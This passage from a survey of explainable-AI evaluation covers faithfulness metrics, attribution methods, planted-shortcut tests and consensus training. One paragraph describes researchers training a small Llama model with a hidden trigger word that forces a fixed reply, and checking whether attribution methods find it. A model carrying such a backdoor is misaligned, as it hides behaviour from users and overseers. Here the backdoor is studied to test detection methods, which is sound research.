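Here the target is 0.4, which requires a power of 1/2 for the sharp explanation and about 4 for the blunt one. The order of the words within each explanation stays the same, but both explanations now keep 1.6 words on average, and the sharp one scores much better. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

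The flaw had a large effect on the scores of real explanations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on IMDb reviews, random numbers kept an average of 80 words and ranked second of eight methods on uncorrected soft sufficiency, with a score of 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, kept 62 words and ranked first with 0.138. Value Zeroing, which blanks a word's representation inside the model and records the effect, kept 8 words and ranked last with 0.032. After the correction, random numbers ranked last on both Llama and a Mistral model. Value Zeroing ranked first on one model and second on the other, ahead of Grad-ELLM on both.

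The corrected comprehensiveness is less convincing. On the SST-2 film-review sentences, random numbers scored better than seven of the eight real methods on one model and all eight on the other. Even corrected sufficiency gave poor results on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where random numbers scored better than three of the seven real methods on IMDb. Equal shares remove one unfair advantage, but the altered inputs still contain all-zero embeddings that match no real word, a limitation that Huang and Chan accept.

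The paper reports that Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both smaller models. But Grad-ELLM combines information from multiple layers, and the researchers chose how many for each dataset and model by trying several numbers and keeping the one that scored best on the corrected metrics. The result also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention after words are removed. When the researchers froze the attention weights at their original values, Grad-ELLM kept its lead on only one of the two models. Recomputing attention measures how the model would perform without the words, while freezing it isolates what the words contributed to the original calculation.

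### One word or a whole answer

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those already generated. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for such a model has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and which parts of the input can be assigned importance.

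In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If importance can go to any word the model read before producing "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If importance can go only to words in the user's prompt, most of it goes to "black".

The difference matters when a developer is tracing an error. Suppose a model's summary contains an invented fact, and an attribution puts most of the weight on the summary's own earlier words. The source document may still have played a part by leading the model to write those earlier words, since the attribution only shows which words helped to predict the next one. To find out which passage of the document contributed to the error, the developer has to hold the earlier words fixed and divide the importance among the document's words.

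Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total importance, the user's question 25%, the general instructions 10%, and formatting markers 36%. Excluding the model's own words changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared an average of 56% of their top five tokens.

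Holding earlier words fixed can also hide a cause. Suppose a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the model answers "Paris, France". With "Paris" already written, "France" is almost certain whether or not the question mentions "Eiffel", so the word gets almost no importance for "France". For the whole answer, the usual score adds up the log-probability of each word given the words before it:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

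Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{1:T}$ is the answer. If removing "Eiffel" lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.02, the total falls by about 3.7, and "Eiffel" becomes one of the most important words in the question.

The choice of score matters even for a single token. Nguyen compared attributions for a token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, and its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Computational error may explain some of the disagreement. Integrated gradients should add up to the change in the score between the baseline and the input, but with 200 steps on this model, their sum typically missed that change by 47%. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path from the baseline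 to the input. Freezing the selection reduced the error to 17%.

Nguyen's rule for testing an attribution is to change only the parts of the input that could receive importance, leave everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the attribution explains. When the attribution explains a whole answer, the researcher should alter the prompt and score the original answer again, rather than let the model write a new one, which would test something else.

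### What researchers can standardise

Some of these settings are unrelated to what a user wants to know, so researchers can fix them for everyone. Every method in a comparison should keep the same share of the text and use the same replacement, score and number of random trials. Every comparison should include a random ranking, and tests on images should also include random blocks.

Other settings determine which question the explanation answers. A developer who wants to shorten prompts should delete words, since that is what will happen in use. Someone who wants to know whether "superb" mattered more than a typical adjective should replace it with plausible alternatives, much as a lender explaining a refusal has to choose which applicant to use for comparison. Choosing whether to explain one word or a whole answer, and whether the model's own earlier words can be assigned importance, also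 changes the question. Nguyen treats these choices as dependent on the purpose of the explanation.

When several replacements suit the purpose, researchers can run the test with each. If the same explanation scores highest every time, the choice of replacement matters little. If the highest-scoring explanation changes, they should report each result instead of an average.

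## Tests in which the model's reason is known

Researchers can test an explanation without a faithfulness metric by building a rule into the training data or the model itself, then checking whether the explanation matches the rule. This check removes no words, so researchers don't have to decide what to replace them with. The same rules can also be used to test the metrics, since a good metric should score an explanation that gives the real reason higher than one that gives a false reason.

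### Shortcut words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They had seen methods contradict each other about a BERT sentiment classifier. For one review, the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest importance, while LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a label couldn't tell from these results whether it does.

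The rules use invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original texts. Under the simplest rule, one token makes a text positive and another makes it negative. Under the context rule, those tokens determine the label only if a further token is also in the text. Under the order rule, both label tokens are present and the first one determines the label. The researchers copied random texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, labeled the copies by the rule and added them to the original data, which grew by 20%.

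They then checked that the models used the rule. On new texts that all contained the planted tokens, BiLSTM and BERT models trained on the enlarged data got at least 99.7% right. Models trained only on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

The table shows precision, the share of the planted tokens that an explanation ranks at the top. The top is the first token for the single-token rule and the first two for the other rules.

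| Model and method | SST-2: single | SST-2: context | SST-2: order | IMDb: single | IMDb: context | IMDb: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM: gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| BiLSTM: gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| BiLSTM: integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM: LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
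| BERT: gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT: LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The plain gradient finds almost every planted token on BERT and beats the other methods there on every two-token rule, but on the BiLSTM it finds only about half the tokens of those rules. Gradient times input does better on the BiLSTM, where it scores perfectly for single tokens, than on BERT, where it scores 0.29 on SST-2 sentences. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that let signals bypass its layers. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little.

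A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. The gradient method in the table uses the overall size of the rates for a word's embedding. Averaging those rates instead lets positive and negative ones cancel, and it lowers single-token precision for BERT on SST-2 from 0.99 to just over 0.40. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from mask tokens to padding tokens (which normally fill unused space after a text) raises precision on SST-2 from 0.71 to 0.79 but lowers it on IMDb from 0.99 to 0.28.

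DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME beat the gradient on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a BERT film-review classifier. The gradient does better than LIME on BERT in tests with planted rules, but this doesn't prove the metrics wrong. A planted label depends on one or two tokens, while the sentiment of an ordinary review depends on many words. The gradient's size also has no sign, so it can identify a planted token without showing which label the token supports.

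The accuracy checks don't show that a model learned the whole context rule. Every text in the planted test set contains both tokens, so a model that ignored the context token would still get everything right. An explanation with a precision of 0.50 could then be correct, because the model might have learned only half the rule. Bastings and colleagues made this less likely by adding one of the tokens on its own to some of the ordinary training texts without changing their labels. LIME also recovered 84% of the tokens from the same BiLSTM on SST-2, and since LIME works by masking words, the model must usually have responded to both. The gradient's precision of 0.50 is therefore probably a real failure of the method.

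### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt by setting most of their networks' parameters by hand. Each network has one simple behaviour and its own dataset, much as a unit test in software checks one function of a program.

One test concerns features that cancel each other. A normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, but it means less if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A one-line model, simpler than the networks in the benchmark, shows why this is hard to explain:

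$$f(x, c) = \max(0,\; x - 10c)$$

Here $x$, between 0 and 1, is how much the temperature would lower the risk, $c$ is 1 if the patient has taken the drug and 0 otherwise, and the output is the reduction that remains. For $x = 0.8$ and $c = 1$, the output is 0. Both gradients are 0 at this input and along the whole path from a baseline of zeros, so the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give both features zero. Occlusion gives the temperature 0 and the drug −0.8, because without the drug the output would be 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.4 for the temperature and −0.4 for the drug, reflecting their opposite effects on the output.

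Lee and colleagues scored each method by its mean squared error against the attributions they expected. On the hand-built networks for this test, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all had an error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. On trained networks, the error of integrated gradients fell to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient rarely disappears in all of them. However, the trained networks only approximate the rule, so the expected attributions may not be quite right for them.

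Kernel SHAP had the largest error, 0.470, although it also estimates Shapley values. Lee and colleagues blame its linear formula, which they say cannot fit a nonlinear model. That can't be the whole reason, because the same linear formula gives exact Shapley values for any model if fitted to every combination of features. Kernel SHAP probably sampled too few combinations of this test's 20 features.

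Another test exposed a software bug. In this test, some features raise the scores of all classes equally and so cannot affect the prediction. DeepLIFT should give them no importance, but its error on the hand-built networks was 62.9, while every other method's was zero. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's steps at the wrong stage. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On trained networks the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a researcher who tested only those would probably have missed the bug.

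Even for hand-built networks, the expected attributions depend on how researchers define importance. Lee and colleagues derived most of theirs by replacing features with a baseline, usually zero. They had no expected attributions for two of their 12 tests and used other metrics by default, including infidelity for one test.

They also trained a small Llama 3.2 model to reply with a fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. No method put more than 8% of the total importance on the trigger. They then tested a version trained to obey the trigger more reliably, at some cost to its other abilities. Occlusion put 100% of the importance on the trigger, Shapley sampling 67%, LIME 37% and integrated gradients 4%. The low scores for the first version are hard to interpret, because the methods may have missed the trigger or other words may also have influenced the model.

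### Deciding what a correct explanation is

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers must define a correct explanation mathematically before they test for one, and that many methods lack such a definition. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues never stated which features LIME should highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important.

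The main example is a suppressor, a feature that contains no information about the target by itself but helps a model correct another feature. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, so an attribution will give age some importance. A doctor might then wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease.

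In the simplest version, the target $y$ and the suppressor $x_2$ are unrelated, and the other feature is $x_1 = y - x_2$. The model $f = x_1 + x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly. If $y = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, then $x_1 = -2$ and the output is 1. Replacing $x_2$ with 0 while keeping $x_1$ at −2 changes the output to −2, so a removal test treats $x_2$ as important. But if $x_2$ had actually been 0, $x_1$ would have been 1 and the output would still have been 1.

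Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that they call the statistical association property. If a method gives feature $x_j$ importance, then $x_j$ must be statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all fail this test because they can give importance to suppressors. Faithfulness metrics do not detect the failure, since removing a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse.

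The requirement makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease, but not for someone who wants to know which inputs the model's calculation uses, because $f = x_1 + x_2$ uses $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different definitions, but argue that even a developer checking a model needs to know why it uses a feature. A hiring model might use an applicant's sex to discriminate or to remove the effect of sex from another measurement, and an attribution would not show which.

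Under that requirement, Bastings and colleagues are wrong to count the context token as one of the two tokens that an explanation of their context rule should find. The token appears about equally often with positive and negative labels in the balanced film-review data, so it has no association with the label by itself. But the model needs it to apply the rule, so Bastings and colleagues' answer is better for a developer looking for shortcuts.

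### Metrics tested on decision trees

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested fidelity metrics on models whose reasons were known. They trained decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no checks on individual pixels. For each image, they marked the pixels the tree had checked and gave each an importance based on how well its check had separated the training images. They assumed these explanations were perfect, so they considered any metric that gave them an imperfect score faulty.

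The trees predicted a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses were in an image. One dataset had black backgrounds and the other had textured ones. The table gives the average scores over 2,000 images from each.

| Metric | Score that the researchers treated as perfect | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
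| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. They also reported that all four did worse on textured backgrounds, where blacked-out pixels look less natural, but region perturbation in fact did slightly better.

Their conclusion depends on the explanations being perfect by each metric's standard, which is doubtful. Suppose a decision tree tests whether a certain pixel is bright, and the pixel is black. An explanation that marks this pixel is correct, but if a metric is computed by setting the pixel to black, the pixel stays the same and so does the prediction. Region perturbation averages the change in the output as parts of the image are removed, so its best possible value depends on the model and need not be 1.

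The problem is clearest in the infidelity figure, which scores the importance numbers as forecasts of how much the output will change when the input is altered. The trees' outputs always lie between −0.92 and 0.92, so no alteration can change the output by more than 1.84. The average squared error was 86 million, so the forecasts were typically wrong by about 9,300. The importance numbers were evidently on a different scale from the output, so they could correctly identify the pixels the tree used and still be useless as forecasts. The experiment supports Haufe and colleagues' argument more than it discredits the metrics.

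### Explanations from models with edited facts

Chan and colleagues tested metrics by pairing real attributions with random numbers. Random text would not make a believable written explanation, so in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create their pairs by changing what a model treats as fact, a method they call causal diagnosticity.

Take the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" The researchers make one copy of a language model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer, and the matching sentence about a lawyer is unfaithful to it. A metric $F$ scores both sentences on the first copy, and its diagnosticity is the share of pairs $Z$ in which the faithful explanation $u$ scores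 higher than the unfaithful one $v$:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(u) > F(v)\bigr]$$

The tasks include checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. In most of the experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed a fact by stating the new one in the prompt, and they used prepared explanations instead of the model's own. They also tried changing facts with MEMIT, which changes the model's parameters. The table gives the fact-checking results from their February 2025 preprint. CC-SHAP has two rows because it can score reasoning written before the answer or an explanation written afterwards.

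| Metric | What it does | Qwen2.5-7B, fact in prompt | Gemma 2 9B, fact in prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | replaces the explanation with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Early answering | cuts the explanation short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the explanation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Adding mistakes | replaces a word with its opposite | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
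| CC-SHAP, reasoning | compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP, afterwards | makes the same comparison | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Simulatability | tests whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | adds a word to the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it if the answer changes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

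For the first four metrics, the researchers compare the model's confidence in its answer before and after they alter the explanation. They treat a large change as a sign of faithfulness, except when the alteration is a paraphrase, where they treat a small change as the sign.

Simulatability and counterfactual edits score near zero because most pairs tie and ties count as failures, not because these metrics rate unfaithful explanations higher. Ties also counted as failures for top-word flips in Chan and colleagues' test. When Zaman and Srivastava turned filler tokens into a pass-or-fail metric, its score on Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.008 for the same reason. They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic than pass-or-fail ones. That is true for separating two explanations of one answer, but counting each tie as half a success would make the comparison fairer.

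The filler tokens metric had the best result on Qwen, but on Gemma it ranked the faithful explanation higher in only 28% of pairs. Even on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, it scored only 0.30. Validating this metric on one model therefore doesn't show that it is reliable on another.

The editing method also matters more than Zaman and Srivastava suggest. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the fact-checking scores under the two methods and conclude that the choice makes no significant difference. But almost all of that correlation comes from the two metrics that score near zero. Without them, the correlation across the remaining six rows is about −0.37. Six rows are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign in them that the same metrics do well under both methods. When they edited the model by changing its parameters, only post-hoc CC-SHAP scored significantly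 above 0.50 on this task.

Either kind of edit can also fail. The researchers checked this by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable for each model than the other one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogies, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The highest score in their main results, 0.94 for CC-SHAP on Gemma, comes from the analogies, so it is poor evidence that CC-SHAP identifies faithful explanations.

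The preprint states that no metric beats 0.50 across all models and tasks. Paraphrasing scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and its highest score was 0.61. The preprint calls paraphrasing the most reliable metric, but the version Zaman and Srivastava published that November reports that filler tokens performed best overall.

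### From planted reasons to natural ones

Planted rules are usually simpler than the reasons a model learns on its own. A method can find a simple rule and miss a slightly harder one. For the BiLSTM on IMDb reviews, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for the context rule. Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". But many reviews have no such phrase, and their evidence is spread over words that are partly redundant.

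A trained model may also use something other than what the researchers intended. Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognise shapes on backgrounds that gave no clue to the answer. Attributions for a convolutional network assigned about 95% of the importance to the shape, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer, an image model built from attention layers. The transformer's remaining 30% or so may be an error in the attributions, or the transformer may have responded to the background.

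Written explanations raise a further difficulty, because they can express the model's reason in different words from the researcher's. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn that reasoning that omits the words of the hint is not necessarily unfaithful. They recommend adding other tests, including ones that alter the written reasoning. Their earlier results suggest checking those tests on the particular model first.

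Haufe and colleagues regard tests with known answers as only a partial validation, because no set of artificial cases covers everything that happens in real data. They consider such tests better for ruling methods out than for confirming that they work. If an attribution method misses a word that alone determines a model's answer, a developer has little reason to trust it with subtler evidence.

Bastings and colleagues recommend their procedure to developers who suspect a particular kind of shortcut. The developer plants a similar rule in their own data, trains a model of the same type and sees which method finds the rule. This is more informative than a general ranking of methods, but the developer must then apply the chosen method to the original model, whose reasons are still unknown.

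## Training a model so that its explanations agree

Planting a rule can show a developer which explanation methods to trust, but it takes extra data and a second model. Some researchers have tried to remove the disagreement instead, either by changing the model or by merging the conflicting explanations.

### Rewarding agreement during training

A network normally learns by lowering its task loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the training labels. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a reward for agreement. At each step of training, they compute two attributions for every example, the plain gradient $E_1$ and integrated gradients $E_2$, and adjust the network to lower

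$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr]$$

Here $p$ is Pearson's r between the importance numbers, and $s$ is Spearman's rho between their ranks by size. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between agreement and accuracy, and $\mu$ sets how much the ranks count compared with the numbers. The paper has a plus sign where this formula has a minus. A plus would reward disagreement, so it is presumably a misprint.

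Suppose $\mu$ is 0.75, the task loss is 0.40, $\rho$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 0.8, so the agreement in the brackets is 0.65. A possible change to the network would raise agreement to 0.75 but also raise the task loss to 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this change lowers the total from −0.125 to −0.150, so training pushes the network towards it, but with $\lambda = 0.25$ the total rises from 0.1375 to 0.15 and training pushes the network away from it.

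Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on three datasets, covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity, each with six or seven features and two classes. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. On unseen housing data, the gradient and integrated gradients put 87% of feature pairs in the same order without consensus training, and 96% with it at $\lambda = 0.5$. Agreement also rose between methods that were not in the loss. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%.

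The cost in accuracy was small at the settings they used for most experiments ($\lambda = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.75$):

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Consensus training | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| Californian housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

The researchers included a linear model because anyone satisfied with its accuracy could use it instead and have a model that is simple to explain. Consensus training does not always produce a more accurate model than this one. On the housing data, a network trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ and only Pearson's r in the reward reached 80.3% accuracy, below the linear model. The comparison with ordinary training is slightly uneven, because the ordinary networks made 30 passes through the training data and those with $\lambda = 0.5$ made 50.

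### Why the methods came to agree

Consensus training may have made the networks simpler. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured simplicity by fitting a linear formula to a network's output across flat slices through the data. On the electricity data, the formula fitted better as $\lambda$ increased. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, made networks about as linear but hardly improved agreement.

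This is less surprising given that methods can disagree even about an exactly linear model. In the earlier example, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), the gradient ranks $x_1$ first and gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first. If training changed the model to $6x_1 + x_2$, both methods would rank $x_1$ first, with scores of 6 and 1 for the gradient, and 6 and 5 for gradient times input. Both rankings would be correct, but only because the model would now rely more on $x_1$. The paper does not report whether its networks changed in this way.

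Training could also align the explanations while leaving the model's behaviour almost untouched. Add a tiny ripple to the original model:

$$f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin\bigl(500(x_2-5)\bigr)$$

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but at $x_2 = 5$ it adds 5 to the slope. The gradient becomes 3 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$, so the gradient and gradient times input now both rank $x_2$ first. Yet raising $x_1$ by 0.1 still adds 0.30 to the output, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds about 0.10. The methods agree because the gradient no longer reflects how the output responds to changes large enough to notice.

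Two of the paper's results count against this explanation. The networks' outputs became smoother on the slices, and LIME and SHAP agreed more with each other. Those two methods measure the effects of larger changes, so a ripple would barely affect their results.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the explanations had become uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explanation ranked at least one of these in its top five. A random ranking would have one in the top five over 98% of the time. Across six methods and three datasets, consensus training lowered the rate in 12 of the 18 combinations, left it at zero in one and raised it in five. All five increases were on the housing data, where the rate for SHAP rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

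The researchers concluded that consensus training had not corrupted the explanations. The test rules out a complete breakdown, but it does not check the order of the real features. The housing results also do not prove that SHAP got worse, because a network can overfit random features, and an accurate SHAP explanation would then include them.

### Agreement as a side effect in text classifiers

Jukić and colleagues raised agreement without rewarding it. They suspected that methods disagree partly because a network's internal states at different word positions become too similar, so that each state describes the whole sentence more than its own word. One of their remedies, called tying, adds a penalty during training for the distance between each position's state $h_i$ and the embedding $e_i$ of the word there:

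$$\text{tying} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - e_i\rVert_2^2$$

where $T$ is the number of words. The other, conicity, penalises states that all point in nearly the same direction.

On DistilBERT, tying raised the average Pearson's r between methods on all four datasets. For example, r rose from 0.28 to 0.60 on film-review sentences and from 0.36 to 0.51 on IMDb reviews. F1 fell by at most 0.01 on any dataset. The researchers had chosen the strongest penalty that lowered F1 by no more than three points in a preliminary check. Conicity worked less reliably. It left r almost unchanged on two DistilBERT datasets, and on the BiLSTM it lowered r for IMDb reviews from 0.72 to 0.64.

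Tying is plausibly linked to faithfulness because it pushes each position to represent mostly its own word, as in Jain and Wallace's simpler network. The loss also has no term for the explanations, so training doesn't directly reward the network for making them similar.

Jukić and colleagues add that both penalties had already made attention weights more faithful in earlier work. Part of the evidence for this was the weights' agreement with integrated gradients. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that treating agreement as evidence assumes that most of the methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify.

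### Combining explanations or choosing another model

A developer who cannot retrain a model can merge its explanations instead. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's importance values to ranks, measures how well each method matches the others, and averages the ranks, giving more weight to the methods that match best. In the paper's formula the weights cancel out and leave a plain average, but the reported scores differ from those of a plain average, so the program presumably applied the weights as the text describes.

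They combined LIME, Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP, integrated gradients and MAPLE, which fits local linear models using a random forest. To score the combined explanation, they used it to weight the features in a separate predictor, which labels an example from the five most similar ones. The explanation scored higher when this predictor was more accurate.

For explanations of single predictions, Pirie and colleagues' version of the weighting matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven of eight datasets. But giving every feature equal weight, which doesn't use any explanation, beat their version on three datasets and tied on three more. On a dataset of wines, Deep SHAP and integrated gradients each scored 0.94 alone, while every combination scored between 0.78 and 0.83.

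These scores do not measure faithfulness, because the test runs a different predictor, not the network being explained. If the network relied on a useless feature, a faithful explanation would emphasise that feature and make the other predictor perform worse.

*A Unified Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing the Transparency of Explainable AI* (2024) combines two kinds of explanation method for images, one that hides parts of the image and one that uses gradients. If they give a region importances $P$ and $G$, the combined value is the larger of the two, multiplied by $1 + 5PG$. A region with 0.8 and 0.5 gets 2.4, while one with 0.8 and 0 stays at 0.8. This avoids combining two versions of the same method, but a region that only one method can detect still becomes less important relative to regions that both detect.

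Another option is to pick a different model. In *EXAGREE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) search among models of similar accuracy for one whose feature ranking matches the ranking a particular user prefers. They report gains of up to 0.43 in faithfulness and 0.51 in plausibility on six datasets, without loss of accuracy. Faithfulness here is the rank correlation with the ranking implied by a reference model's parameters, and plausibility is the rank correlation with the user's preferred ranking.

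This can be useful to a hospital that wants a model to rely on clinical measurements instead of, say, the name of the ward, but it is risky for an auditor, who needs to find out when a model relies on something unexpected. Neither *EXAGREE* nor consensus training can explain a decision an earlier model made.

### One opinion counted twice

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could have been wrong separately. Suppose three methods each answer a yes-or-no question about a model correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of the methods always give the same answer, that answer is always the majority, so the majority is right only 70% of the time.

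Gradient times input and integrated gradients are close relatives, and they agreed strongly on Krishna and colleagues' tabular data. The example of the fever drug shows how a vote can go wrong when both take part. Add the patient's age, $a$, to the earlier model:

$$f = \max(0,\; x - 10c) + 0.1a$$

When the temperature effect is $x = 0.8$, the patient has taken the drug ($c = 1$) and $a = 1$, the output is 0.1. The attributions below use a baseline of zeros.

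| Method | Temperature | Drug | Age | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | age |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | age |
| Occlusion | 0 | −0.8 | 0.1 | drug |

Age wins the vote two to one, but removing the drug changes the output by 0.8, eight times as much as removing age. Both gradient methods fail to detect this because the gradient is again zero. If the developer leaves out either gradient method, the vote is tied. If the developer instead adds two slightly different versions of occlusion, the drug wins three to two, even though the added versions reveal nothing new about the model.

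Weighting methods by agreement makes this worse. If we measure agreement by the overlap of top features with $k = 1$, and count each method's overlap with itself as AGREE's formula does, the two gradient methods each get a weight of 2/3 and occlusion gets 1/3. The gradient methods' combined share of the vote rises from 67% to 80%.

Including closely related methods also inflates average agreement. For the BiLSTM on a dataset of questions, Jukić and colleagues report an average Kendall's tau of 0.37 across the six pairs of their four methods. Most of that average comes from two pairs of related methods. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical rankings, for a tau of 1.00, and Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients had a tau of 0.66. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP each had a tau of only 0.12 with Grad-SHAP and 0.15 with integrated gradients.

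There is only limited recent evidence that related explanation methods agree more than unrelated ones in a larger text model. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods. SHAP and LIME shared about nine on average, while SHAP and a method that combines attention with gradients shared about six. However, the comparison covers only five abstracts, one per category, and some unrelated pairs agreed almost as well as SHAP and LIME.

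It is easier to make models independent of each other than to make explanation methods independent. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) averages SHAP values over separately trained models. When two features carry similar information, each model may arbitrarily rely more on one of them, and averaging cancels out these choices. But the average describes which features such models tend to use, while a person affected by one model's decision needs to know which features that model used.

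### When agreement would be evidence

Consensus still has practical value. If several methods that measure different things give the same ranking, the reader's conclusion no longer depends on which method the developer chose, and the developer has less room to pick the most convenient one. A model that is closer to linear is also easier to describe accurately over a wide range of inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) supports changing the training because ordinary training rewards only prediction, which doesn't guarantee that explanations computed afterwards will work.

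*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that when equally accurate models had similar explanations, those explanations tended to match the real relationships in the data more closely. But the study compared explanations across models, not across explanation methods. A model can also ignore a real relationship, so an explanation that matches the data may not be faithful to the model. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) adds that a misleading feature, such as constant background noise, can produce high agreement between models or methods.

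A planted rule would give a more direct test of consensus training. Researchers could train two networks for the same number of steps, one with the agreement term and one without, on reviews in which an invented word determines the label, and check that both networks use the word. If LIME and occlusion, which are not in the training loss, identified the word more often in the consensus-trained network, its explanations would be more faithful. If the two methods agreed more but identified the word no more often, training would only have made them more alike. Researchers could also compare how often the methods identify the word when they agree and when they don't, to test whether disagreement is a useful warning sign for individual predictions.

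## Choosing the reasons for a credit denial

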